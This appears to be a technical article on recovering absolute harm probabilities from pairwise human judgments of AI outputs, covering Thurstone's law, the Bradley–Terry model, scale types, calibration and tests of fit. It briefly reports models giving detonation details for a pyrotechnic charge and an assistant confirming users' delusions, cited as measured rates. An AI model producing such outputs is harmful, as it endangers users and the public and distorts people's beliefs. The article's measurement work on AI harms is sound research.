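# Recovering absolute harm probabilities from pairwise human judgments of AI outputs

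## What would an absolute estimate of AI harm say?

Researchers who study the harms of AI systems often collect pairwise judgments, in which a person sees two chatbot answers, or two descriptions of how a system might behave, and picks the one that is more harmful or more likely. Psychologists and statisticians have been turning these judgments into numerical scales since the 1920s. AI developers now use the judgments to train reward models, which score a system's outputs.

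Pairwise judgments produce only relative numbers. A judge who says answer A is worse than answer B hasn't said how often either answer hurts anyone. An absolute estimate expresses harm in real units, such as one injury per 50,000 conversations or an average loss of $200 per case. Engineers worked on converting relative judgments into absolute figures in the 1980s, when they needed error probabilities for nuclear plant operators and had few records to calculate them from.

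### Four meanings of "worse"

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, printed two answers that OpenAI's models gave to one request. The user wanted the electrical details for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away, which a fireworks technician might need and so might somebody building a bomb. The model o3 supplied a calculation and a parts list. The later GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to fire codes and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for a vendor. Most judges would presumably call o3's answer the more harmful one. They could mean any of four things by it:

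- the probability *p* that the system produces such an output at all
- the probability *q* that the output, once it exists, leads to harm
- the severity *s* of that harm if it occurs
- the expected harm, which is the product *p* × *q* × *s*

A side-by-side display gives a judge no information about *p*, because both answers are already on the screen. When Yuan and colleagues worded the request to o3 slightly more suspiciously, it refused outright, so how often the bad answer appears depends on phrasing that the judge of a single pair never sees. *q* depends on who is asking and whether they could have found the same material elsewhere, and severity depends on what they then do with it.

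The four can point in different directions. Suppose system A writes a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, and one in 10,000 of those answers leads to a loss of $10,000. System B writes one for every 100,000 requests, but one in 100 of them leads to a loss of $1 million. A is worse by a factor of 100 if "worse" means producing dangerous answers. The chance of harm per request is the same for both, one in 10 million. In expected harm B is worse by a factor of 100, at ten cents per request against a tenth of a cent. (A real system has many kinds of bad output, and its expected harm is the sum of such products over all of them.)

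"Harm probability" is therefore the chance that a stated harmful event occurs per stated unit of use, where the event may be the output itself or the injury that follows from it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reported these two separately after having AI classifiers read 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In 0.076% of conversations they found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% they found signs of actual distortion. They looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so the second figure is not a share of the first, and dividing it by the first does not give *q*. The second figure is also probably too low, since a user who acts on a false belief may never come back to mention it.

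Instructions to judges often combine these meanings. *HarmProfile* (2026) had a language model choose the more harmful of two responses by considering specificity, completeness and the potential for real-world harm. Specificity and completeness are features of the text that relate mostly to *q*, while the potential for real-world harm could mean *q*, *s* or both. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) had people give three outputs a single ranking, without ties, based on discriminatory language, the promotion of harm and the invasion of privacy. Each judge had to decide how much each criterion counted, so two judges could rank the outputs in opposite orders without either being wrong.

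This problem also arises outside AI. *An overview of Paired Comparison Methods*, by van Dorp, reproduces a questionnaire in which maritime experts compared traffic situations so that analysts could estimate the relative probability of a ferry collision. The answer scale ran from "Situation 1 is worse" to "Situation 2 is worse". An expert who took "worse" to mean that more passengers would drown could have answered in good faith and still distorted the probability estimate.

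The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (*Article 3*, in the European Commission's text), but gives no formula.

### Units and conditions

A harm probability needs a unit because the same events yield different figures depending on how people count them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal thinking in about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.05% of messages. These are rates of distress among users rather than of harm by the model, but the arithmetic is the same. If such messages were spread randomly across users, someone who sent 50 messages in a week would have about a 2.5% chance of sending at least one, far above 0.15%. Part of the gap exists because the message figure includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones. Much of the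 rest is probably due to a small number of people sending many of the messages.

The conversion behind that 2.5% assumes that outputs fail independently. If each output fails with probability *p*, a conversation of *n* outputs contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure rate of one in 10,000 per output becomes about one in 500 per conversation of 20 outputs. The independence assumption is the weak point, and without data on how failures cluster, any conversion between units is a guess.

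People use chatbots so much that even a tiny rate of harm per output can produce harmful outputs every day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note that a one-in-a-million chance per query, at a million queries a day, produces one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%; their footnote puts it at roughly 1, using an approximation that works only for much rarer events.) Sharma and colleagues similarly calculate that their 0.076% rate would mean about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

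The unit also has to include the number of attempts, because models that tie on one attempt can differ over many. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to several small open models. When each model gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

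The conditions behind an estimate matter as much as its units. In the same experiments, rewording a question in ways that looked harmless changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, their term for distorted beliefs, values and actions, in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those on software. OpenAI reports that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate among users.

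Sharma and colleagues provide an estimate that meets these demands. Among consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, 0.076% showed severe potential for reality distortion, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5 under a written scheme. They reached this figure by classifying conversations and counting them. The difficulty with pairwise judgments is producing such an estimate without a count.

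### Types of scale

Measurement theorists classify scales by how much of a number is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces the usual classification to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) puts it in mathematical form by specifying, for each type of scale, the changes one can make to all the numbers at once without losing information.

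| Scale | Everyday example | Permitted change to every number *x* | What has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Beaufort wind scale | any change that keeps the order | which is greater |
| Interval | temperature in Celsius | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | comparisons of differences |
| Ratio | weight in kilograms | *ax*, with *a* above zero | ratios as well |
| Absolute | number of people in a room | none | the number itself |

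Temperature shows why the type matters. A rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is an increase of 10%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 51.8 degrees, is an increase of 3.6%. Neither percentage measures how much warmer the weather became, because the zero of each scale is set by convention.

Probability belongs in the last row of the table because its endpoints are fixed at zero, for an event that cannot happen, and one, for an event that must. Simple tallies of pairwise judgments belong in the first row. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) explain in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that counting how often judges chose each item yields only an order, and that a statistical model can turn these counts into an interval scale. An interval scale is more informative than an order, but it is still two rows above probability in the table.

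Severity is a harder case, because expected harm is probability times severity, and that product makes sense only if zero severity means no harm. For example, a harm with probability 0.02 and severity 1 has a product of 0.02, while one with probability 0.01 and severity 3 has a product of 0.03, so the second looks worse. An interval scale permits adding 10 to both severities, which changes the products to 0.22 and 0.13 and makes the first look worse, even though the harms themselves are the same.

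Numerical ratings of harm are not necessarily on an absolute scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A rating of 60 does not mean a 60% probability of harm, and two people who consider a prompt equally harmful may rate it 60 and 40. The participants also disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to high harm than about milder ones.

### Calibration

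An estimate can have the right form for a probability and still be wrong, so the test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines it over the long run: of all the statements to which a calibrated judge gives a probability of 0.8, 80% turn out to be true. A single case is very weak evidence, because a judge who gives 0.7 to a statement that proves false may still be calibrated. But a judge who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 prove true, is badly calibrated.

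If an analyst assigns a 1% chance of a privacy leak to each of 2,000 AI conversations and a 5% chance to each of another 2,000, calibration requires about 20 leaks in the first group and 100 in the second. Suppose reviewers find 60 and 300. The analyst ordered the groups correctly and got the ratio between them right, but both probabilities were too low by a factor of three.

Estimates can also be calibrated without distinguishing between conversations. An analyst who gave all 4,000 conversations the overall rate of 9% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which ones were more likely to be harmful. Pairwise judgments can help distinguish the conversations, but they don't supply the overall rate.

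### Why people collect comparisons at all

Direct estimation, the obvious way to get absolute numbers, means asking judges for the probability itself. One objection is that few people have any feel for very small probabilities. Van Dorp, who studies accident risk, notes that nobody is born with a sense of what one in a million is like, and would directly ask only experts who have seen the event many times. Rare harms usually have no such experts. Many people also don't clearly understand what a probability is.

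Studies of direct estimates give some support to this caution. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to 1976 and found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, perhaps because they state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained. People judging one-in-a-million AI failures get no comparable feedback.

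Choosing between two items is also easier than scoring each one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who work mainly on image quality, observe that raters need careful training to agree on what a score means, and even then their use of the scale varies between people and from day to day. One well-known set of rated images required seven sessions, each limited to a single kind of distortion, and then eight further experiments to bring the scores onto a common scale. A judge who only picks the better of two images doesn't use a scale, so this problem doesn't arise. The task also suits people without expertise and is usually quicker.

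### When a ranking is enough

Many decisions don't require an absolute estimate of harm. If two versions of a model cost the same and work equally well, a developer can choose the less harmful one. If a team has several problems that would take equal effort to fix, it can start with the worst, provided it ranks them by expected harm rather than by how alarming the text is.

A ranking of harms by probability is not enough to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose a filter costs one cent per conversation and reliably prevents a harm that would cost $5,000. It pays for itself if the probability of harm is above 0.01 / 5,000, or two in a million conversations. By this reckoning, the filter loses money if the probability is one in a million but saves five times its cost if it is one in 100,000. Comparisons can establish that this harm is more likely than twenty others without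 showing whether its probability is above the break-even point. Absolute estimates are also needed to apply a rule that forbids release above a fixed level of risk, or to judge whether a safer model is safe enough to justify choosing it over a more useful one.

Such decisions also need a statement of uncertainty. Van Dorp remarks that an average accident probability of one in a million is not very informative if the true value could be anywhere between one in 10 billion and 90%.

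## What do pairwise judgments fix, and what do they leave open?

A set of pairwise judgments contains only choices, such as 40 of 50 judges calling output A more harmful than output B. To turn those choices into scale values, an analyst needs a theory of how people choose. Analysts still use one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, and its formula lets them work out exactly what they can infer from the choices.

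### The law of comparative judgment

People who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, inferred from this that the impression an item makes on a judge varies. A handwriting sample looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others. Thurstone mostly discussed weights, shades of gray and handwriting, but the theory covers any quality that items can have more or less of, including harmfulness. It has four steps:

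1. Each time a judge looks at item 1, it makes an impression of some strength. Over many occasions these impressions follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, which is the item's scale value, and standard deviation σ₁, which is its spread. Item 2 has its own μ₂ and σ₂.
2. In a comparison, the judge has one impression of each item and picks the item with the stronger one.
3. The difference between the two impressions also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂), where *r* is the correlation between the two impressions.
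4. The judge picks item 1 whenever this difference is above zero, so the chance of that choice is the share of the distribution that lies above zero.

As a formula, the win probability of item 1 is

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Experimenters observe the choices and want the scale values, so Thurstone wrote the law the other way round:

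μ₁ − μ₂ = *x*₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

Here *x*₁₂ is the value of *z* that matches the observed proportion of times judges pick item 1. It is 0 if they pick it half the time, 0.67 if they pick it 75% of the time and 1.28 if 90%.

The correlation *r* accounts for the judge's mood and for contrast between the items. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting samples, which makes *r* positive. A very good sample may make the one beside it look worse, which makes *r* negative. If two scale values are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the judge picks the higher item 76% of the time when *r* is zero and 84% when *r* is 0.5.

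The normal distribution is partly a matter of definition, because Thurstone spaced the items along the scale so that impressions would follow it. An experimenter can still test whether the definition suits the data. If it does, the distance between two items should be the same whichever third item the experimenter compares them with. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis*, another 1927 paper, reports that the distributions in most experiments were reasonably close to normal, but that the normal curve didn't suit certain items.

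The full law has too many unknowns to be solvable. Every pair could have its own correlation, so each new observation would bring a new unknown with it. Thurstone therefore described five cases, each with stronger assumptions than the last. Case I has a single correlation for all pairs and one judge who makes every comparison many times. Case II extends this to a group of judges who each compare every pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV adds that the spreads are nearly equal. Case V makes all the spreads equal. If that common spread also serves as the unit of the scale, the square root becomes √2 and the law shrinks to

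μ₁ − μ₂ = 1.4142 *x*₁₂

Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling and expected Case IV to be the most useful, but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk built Case V into their software. In one of their examples, observers compared three images, each pair 30 times. They preferred the second image to the first 27 times and the third to the second 23 times. Under Case V, the distances between these pairs are 1.81 and 1.03, so the third image is 2.84 better than the first. At that distance, the third image should beat the first about 98% of the time, or 29 times out of 30, and it won all 30 comparisons.

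The assumption of equal spreads can be wrong. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which two pairs both split 71 to 29, although the gap in one pair is one and a half times as wide as the gap in the other.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most AI researchers who analyze pairwise judgments use a different formula. It gives each item *i* a positive strength γ*ᵢ*, and the win probability is the item's share of the pair's total strength:

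P(*i* over *j*) = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item of strength 4 beats an item of strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which is closely related.

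The Bradley–Terry model is similar to Thurstone's. If *u* is the logarithm of an item's strength, the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)), which, as in Thurstone's model, depends only on the difference between two scale values. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that the formula also follows from assumptions like Thurstone's, in which each item makes a fluctuating impression and the stronger impression wins. The impressions follow the skewed Gumbel distribution instead of the normal. The difference between two such impressions then follows the logistic distribution, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal.

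The two models usually give very similar results, according to Hamilton and colleagues. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) say in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that analysts typically prefer the logistic curve because its fatter tails fit real data better and it is easier to compute. The models diverge, however, for items that are far apart. The table shows how often each model predicts the lower item will win when both curves are set to give the higher item a 75% chance of winning at a distance of 1.

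| Distance | Lower item wins, normal curve | Lower item wins, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.35% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

At a distance of 2, telling the curves apart would take thousands of judgments. At a distance of 5, they differ by a factor of about eleven, but the lower item wins so rarely that few experiments would include such a win. This is a problem for harms, whose probabilities can differ by many powers of ten.

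### Distances come from disagreement

Both models estimate the distance between two items from how often judges disagree about them. If every judge picks the same item, the data show which item is higher but put no upper limit on the distance. Fang and colleagues note that an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. Scores are all finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Perfectly consistent judges would therefore produce only a ranking, however many judgments they made.

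Analysts can work around this, but no method recovers the missing information. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, keeping the unanimous pairs made the estimated distances too large, and discarding them made the distances too small. Adding a prior assumption that distances are moderate reduced the error. But part of the answer then comes from the assumption, and that part would be largest for the pairs furthest apart, presumably including a behavior that harms one user in ten paired with one that harms one in 10 million.

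An analyst can instead connect distant items through a chain of intermediate items that judges sometimes confuse with their neighbors, but errors accumulate along the chain. In the same simulations, uncertainty grew with each item's distance from the item used as the zero point.

### Why the data cannot fix a zero or a unit

Suppose an analyst has found scale values and spreads that fit the choices perfectly. Take any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Replace every scale value μ with *a*μ + *b* and every spread σ with *a*σ, and leave the correlations alone. For any two items, the difference between the scale values is now

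(*a*μ₁ + *b*) − (*a*μ₂ + *b*) = *a*(μ₁ − μ₂)

and the spread of the difference between impressions is

√(*a*²σ₁² + *a*²σ₂² − 2*r* · *a*σ₁ · *a*σ₂) = *a*√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

The win probability depends only on the first quantity divided by the second, so *b* drops out and *a* cancels. Every pair therefore has the same win probability as before, and the new numbers fit the choices exactly as well as the old ones. This means the data can't determine *b*, which sets the zero, or *a*, which sets the unit.

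More data doesn't help, because the two sets of numbers give the same probability to every set of choices that judges could make. Ameli and colleagues had about 1.37 million comparisons of 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They still had to set a zero by making the scores average zero, and a unit by fixing the total variation. They warn that without a fixed unit, the numbers can shrink toward zero during fitting.

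The argument doesn't depend on the normal curve either, since the same cancellation happens with any other function of the ratio. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has a proof for reward models that estimate a separate spread for each output.

The Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of the scale by fixing the amount of noise in advance. Its formula therefore contains no spread that could stretch along with the scale values, and only the zero seems to be left open. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk choose a different unit, under which a distance of 1 means that 75% of judges pick the higher item. Thurstone used the spread of one item as the unit and the scale value of one item as the zero.

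Scale values therefore lie on an interval scale, as Celsius temperatures do. Changing the zero and unit does not change the values' order, the ratios between distances or the win probabilities, but this holds only within a set of items that comparisons connect, directly or through other items. If judges compare outputs about medicine only with other outputs about medicine, and outputs about explosives only with other outputs about explosives, each group has its own zero and the data cannot be used to rank one group above the other.

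### Two sets of behaviors with the same comparison data

*UNIBALANCE* (Cooke 2008), a guide to software for analyzing expert judgments, describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that applies directly to probabilities. Experts judge which of two machine components is more likely to fail. The model assumes that each component fails at random, at its own constant rate λ, and that each expert imagines both components running and picks the one that fails first. The chance that component *i* fails before component *j* is λ*ᵢ* / (λ*ᵢ* + λ*ⱼ*), so the strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula are failure rates.

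The same model can describe people judging which of two AI behaviors does harm more often. The table applies it to two imaginary systems with three behaviors each. A rate of 1 in 10 means an average of one harmful event per ten conversations.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of behavior A | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rate of behavior B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Rate of behavior C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
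| Judges who pick A over B | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Judges who pick B over C | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Judges who pick A over C | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Over a million conversations, system 1 would cause about 111,000 harmful events and system 2 about 11, but the judges' choices would be statistically identical for both. Every rate in system 1 is 10,000 times the corresponding rate in system 2, and this factor cancels out of λ*ᵢ* / (λ*ᵢ* + λ*ⱼ*). On a log scale, the factor adds the same constant to every scale value, so the two systems differ only in where the zero lies.

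Bradley and Terry originally scaled the strengths to add up to 1, as Ameli and colleagues note. On that scale, the three behaviors have strengths of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009 in both systems. These numbers estimate how often judges would pick each behavior if they saw all three at once. Because they look like probabilities, readers could mistake them for harm rates when software reports them. As harm rates, they are about nine times too high for system 1 and about 90,000 times too high for system 2.

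Cooke adds that if one rate is known, the others can be calculated from it, which is the idea behind anchor items. This works only if judges choose in proportion to the rates.

### The unit is the judges' own noise

The spread of a judge's impressions is noise, because it makes answers vary when the items stay the same. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed the spread produced by one standard item as the natural unit for psychological scales. He added in *Psychophysical Analysis* that no other absolute unit was known. Two harms that are 2 units apart therefore differ by twice the typical fluctuation in how harmful one of them seems.

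Such a unit changes when the judges change. Thurstone discussed people who practice comparing the brightness of lights. Practice probably doesn't make either light look brighter, but it reduces the fluctuations in how bright each one looks, so people pick the brighter light more often.

Case V uses the spread of judgments as its unit, so a change in that spread can greatly change a scale of harm. Suppose two outputs differ by 1 in how harmful they seem on average, and each has a spread of 1. Judges pick the worse one 76% of the time, and Case V gives a distance of 1. If training then halves the judges' spread and changes nothing else, they pick the worse output 92% of the time and Case V gives a distance of 2, although neither output has become more or less harmful.

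In most studies the noise also includes disagreement between people. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's version of Case V uses a single spread for both the variation between observers and each observer's own inconsistency. A group of similar people would then tend to produce a longer scale than a mixed group. Clearer instructions should also lengthen the scale, if they stop some judges from thinking about severity while others think about likelihood. Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal curve for a group only if prejudices for or against particular features didn't split the judges into camps.

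So even the ratios between harm rates depend on how noisy the judges are. Consider a third AI system whose behaviors do harm in 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 40 conversations. These rates differ by factors of two rather than the factors of ten in the table, so the gaps between them are about 30% as wide on a logarithmic scale. Judges with noise reduced by the same factor would make exactly the same choices as in the table. When 91% of judges pick A over B, A could therefore be ten times as likely as B to do harm, or only twice as likely.

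### From scale values to probabilities

Suppose someone settles the zero and the unit by decree. The scale values are now definite numbers, but they still measure how strong an impression of harm the items make, and a probability is something else. Getting from one to the other takes a link function. (The normal and logistic curves in the two choice models don't do this job, since they turn differences between scale values into win probabilities.)

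Thurstone described a similar difficulty with circles. If people judge which of two circles is larger, their choices yield a scale of apparent size. The order is the same whether "size" means diameter or area, but evenly spaced diameters don't give evenly spaced areas. Someone has to measure some of the circles to find out how apparent size relates to diameter or area.

The choice of link function can matter a great deal for harms. Suppose four behaviors have scale values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the recorded harm rates are 1 in 1,000 conversations for the first and 1 in 10 for the third. The estimates for the other two depend on which quantity the analyst assumes changes by equal amounts with each step on the scale.

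| What rises evenly with the scale value | Probability at 1 | Probability at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| the probability itself | 5.1% | 15% |
| its position on the normal curve | 1.4% | 35% |
| the logarithm of the odds | 1.0% | 54% |
| the logarithm of the probability | 1.0% | 100% |

Every row fits the two recorded probabilities and all the comparisons. Between the recorded values, the estimates differ by a factor of about five. Beyond them, the last row gives a harm probability of 100% at a scale value of 3 and an impossible 1,000% at 4. More comparisons could not show which row is right, because the choices depend on the scale values, which are the same in all four rows.

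Cooke's mental experiment has no explicit link function, but its assumption about what judges imagine implies one. Hal Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* shows how much the link function depends on such assumptions. Stern treats each comparison as a race to score a set number of points. A target of one point gives the Bradley–Terry model, and as the target rises, the model approaches Thurstone's. Judges who imagine waiting to see which behavior causes a harmful event first would pick a behavior 91% of the time if its rate were ten times the other's. If they instead imagined waiting for one behavior to cause three events, a rate about 3.2 times as high would produce the same 91%. We can't observe which they imagined, so we can't infer the ratio of the rates from the 91% alone.

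### Win probability and the chance of harm

When a model predicts that judges will call one output more harmful than another in 80% of comparisons, the 80% is a predicted share of judgments, not the output's chance of causing harm. In Case V, it means that the two outputs are about 1.2 spreads apart. In Cooke's model, it means that the first output causes harm at four times the rate of the second. Those rates could be four events and one event in every ten conversations, or four and one in every 10 million.

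A win probability also changes with the opponent. In the table of two systems, behavior B wins 9% of its comparisons with A and 91% of those with C. Its rate of harm stays at 1 in 100 for the first system and 1 in 1 million for the second, whatever judges compare it with.

The two win probabilities in a pair must also add up to 100% when judges can't declare a tie, so one of the outputs always has a win probability of at least 50%, even if both are harmless. Win probabilities therefore can't be read as harm probabilities, because every pair would then contain an output with at least a 50% chance of hurting somebody.

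Good calibration doesn't remove the problem, because a reward model's win probabilities can be calibrated without determining the absolute probability of harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends testing reward models on calibration and on their accuracy for new pairs, and advises against reading their raw scores as absolute values. A reward model is calibrated in this sense if, when it predicts an 80% chance that judges will prefer an output, they prefer it 80% of the time. It could be equally well calibrated for system 1 and for system 2.

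## What happens when judgments do not fit the model?

To turn percentages into distances, Case V assumes that every item has the same spread, that the impressions of two items are uncorrelated, that items differ along a single dimension, and that all judges draw their impressions from the same distributions. Judgments of harm can violate any of these assumptions. Some violations distort the distances but preserve the order of the items, while others mean that the items have no consistent order.

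### Four assumptions that harm judgments can break

An insult reads much the same on every occasion. Instructions for mixing a pesticide may seem trivial or alarming, depending on how much chemistry the judge remembers that day, so they have a larger spread. Suppose output A has a mean harmfulness of 0 and a spread of 0.5. B and C both have a mean of 1, but B's spread is 0.5 and C's is 2. If the impressions are uncorrelated, Thurstone's law gives these results:

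| Pair | True distance | Spread of the difference | Win probability | Case V distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.71 | 92% | 2.0 |
| C over A | 1 | 2.06 | 69% | 0.69 |
| C over B | 0 | 2.06 | 50% | 0 |

Case V places C about a third as far from A as it places B, although B and C are equally harmful on average. The outputs that judges are least sure about appear closer to all the other outputs than they are, and these probably include unfamiliar harms.

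The correlation between impressions can also vary from pair to pair. A judge who suspects a user of bad intentions will think worse of both answers to that user's request, so impressions of two answers to the same request should be positively correlated. Answers to different requests share less context. With spreads of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Case V turns a true distance of 1 into 1.41, so it would exaggerate differences between answers to the same request. A correlation that is the same for every pair only changes the unit, and Cooke treats it as practically equivalent to no correlation.

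A one-dimensional model fails when "worse" has several meanings. A judge may compare likelihood in one pair and severity in the next, and then no single number per item predicts the choices.

The last assumption fails when groups of judges hold opposing views. Suppose half of them think leaking a home address is far worse than telling a racist joke, and the other half think the opposite. The votes split 50 to 50, so Case V gives a distance of zero, which means equal harm, although no judge thinks the two are equally harmful.

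Cooke's software includes a method, probabilistic inversion, that allows judges to hold different values for the same item. It assumes each judge gives every item a private value between 0 and 1, where the two ends are reference cases that everyone agrees lie above and below all the items. The program starts by treating all values as equally likely, then changes that distribution as little as possible until it reproduces the observed percentages. The output is a distribution of judges' values instead of one value per item. Cooke warns that quite often no distribution reproduces all the percentages, and the program then returns one that only approximates them.

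### Case III and tests of fit

Thurstone's Case III keeps the zero correlation but gives each item its own spread:

μ₁ − μ₂ = *x*₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

With the right spreads, this formula puts C at its true distance from A, since 0.485 × 2.06 = 1. But the spreads are hard to estimate. For *n* items, there are *n* scale values and *n* spreads. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, which leaves 2*n* − 2 unknowns. The judgments supply one percentage per pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. Three items give three percentages for four unknowns, and four items give six percentages for six unknowns. With five or more items, there are more percentages than unknowns, so the extra ones can be used to check the answer.

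An analyst who prefers to keep Case V can at least test it. The statistician Frederick Mosteller published the standard test in 1951:

1. Fit Case V to all the pairs and calculate the win probabilities it predicts.
2. Convert every observed and predicted proportion *p* into the angle arcsin √*p*, which makes the sampling error about equal for all pairs.
3. Square the gaps between observed and predicted angles (in radians), add them up and multiply by 4*N*, where *N* is the number of judgments per pair.
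4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 degrees of freedom.

For A, B and C, a least-squares fit predicts 87% for B over A, 79% for C over A and 62% for B over C. The true figures are 92%, 69% and 50%. If 50 judgments per pair matched the true figures exactly, the test statistic would be 7.3. Sampling error alone pushes it above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test would reject Case V. With 20 judgments per pair and the same percentages, the statistic would be 2.9, and the test would not reject Case V.

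The test also can't detect noise that grows or shrinks equally for all items, because that leaves Case V true and changes only the unit. Some comparison designs also make misfit impossible to detect. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that a related family of tests has no power when the comparisons form a tree, meaning that only one path of comparisons connects any two items. For example, if judges compare 20 AI behaviors with one reference behavior and never with each other, the model will fit perfectly whatever the judges think.

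### Unanimous pairs

Under Case V, as under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous pair gets an infinite distance.

*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) gave nuclear risk analysts a practical fix for unanimous judgments. With *m* experts, the analyst replaces a proportion of 0 with 1/(2(*m* + 1)) and a proportion of 1 with 1 minus that number. This makes the calculation possible, but the distance for a unanimous pair then depends only on the number of experts. It is 2.8 with 20 experts and 4.0 with 200, whether one error is 100 times or a million times as likely as the other.

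Judges will often be unanimous when two behaviors have very different rates of harm. If judges choose in proportion to those rates, and one behavior has ten times the rate of the other, they will choose the less harmful one in one comparison out of 11. At 1,000 times the rate, this falls to one in 1,001, and a panel of 50 judges has about a 5% chance of even one dissenting vote.

Intermediate items solve part of this problem. For example, five behaviors, each ten times as likely to do harm as the next, can link a behavior that does harm in 1 in 10 conversations to one that does harm in 1 in 10 million. They divide the gap into six steps. With 50 judgments per step, four or five judges dissent at each, which is enough to estimate a distance. But even if the model is exactly right, the 95% range for the overall ratio extends by a factor of about ten in either direction. The chain of comparisons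 also contains no loops, so these judgments can't be used to test whether the model fits.

As a sturdier design, Comer and colleagues recommend choosing several tasks as standards, spaced over the range of probabilities, and comparing each standard with every other task. For 20 tasks and five standards, this takes 85 comparisons per expert instead of 190. The design creates closed loops of comparisons, which make it possible to detect misfit. But for harms whose probabilities span many powers of ten, most comparisons with distant standards would still be unanimous.

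### Circular triads

The simplest sign that judgments do not fit the model is a circular triad, in which a judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out how to count these triads without inspecting every triple. Comer and colleagues illustrate the method with one expert who compared six tasks, judging which task in each pair was more likely to go wrong.

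| Task | Judged likelier than | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

In a triple without a loop, exactly one task beats the other two. A task with *a* wins does this in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triples. So the number of circular triads is the number of all triples minus the sum of these terms:

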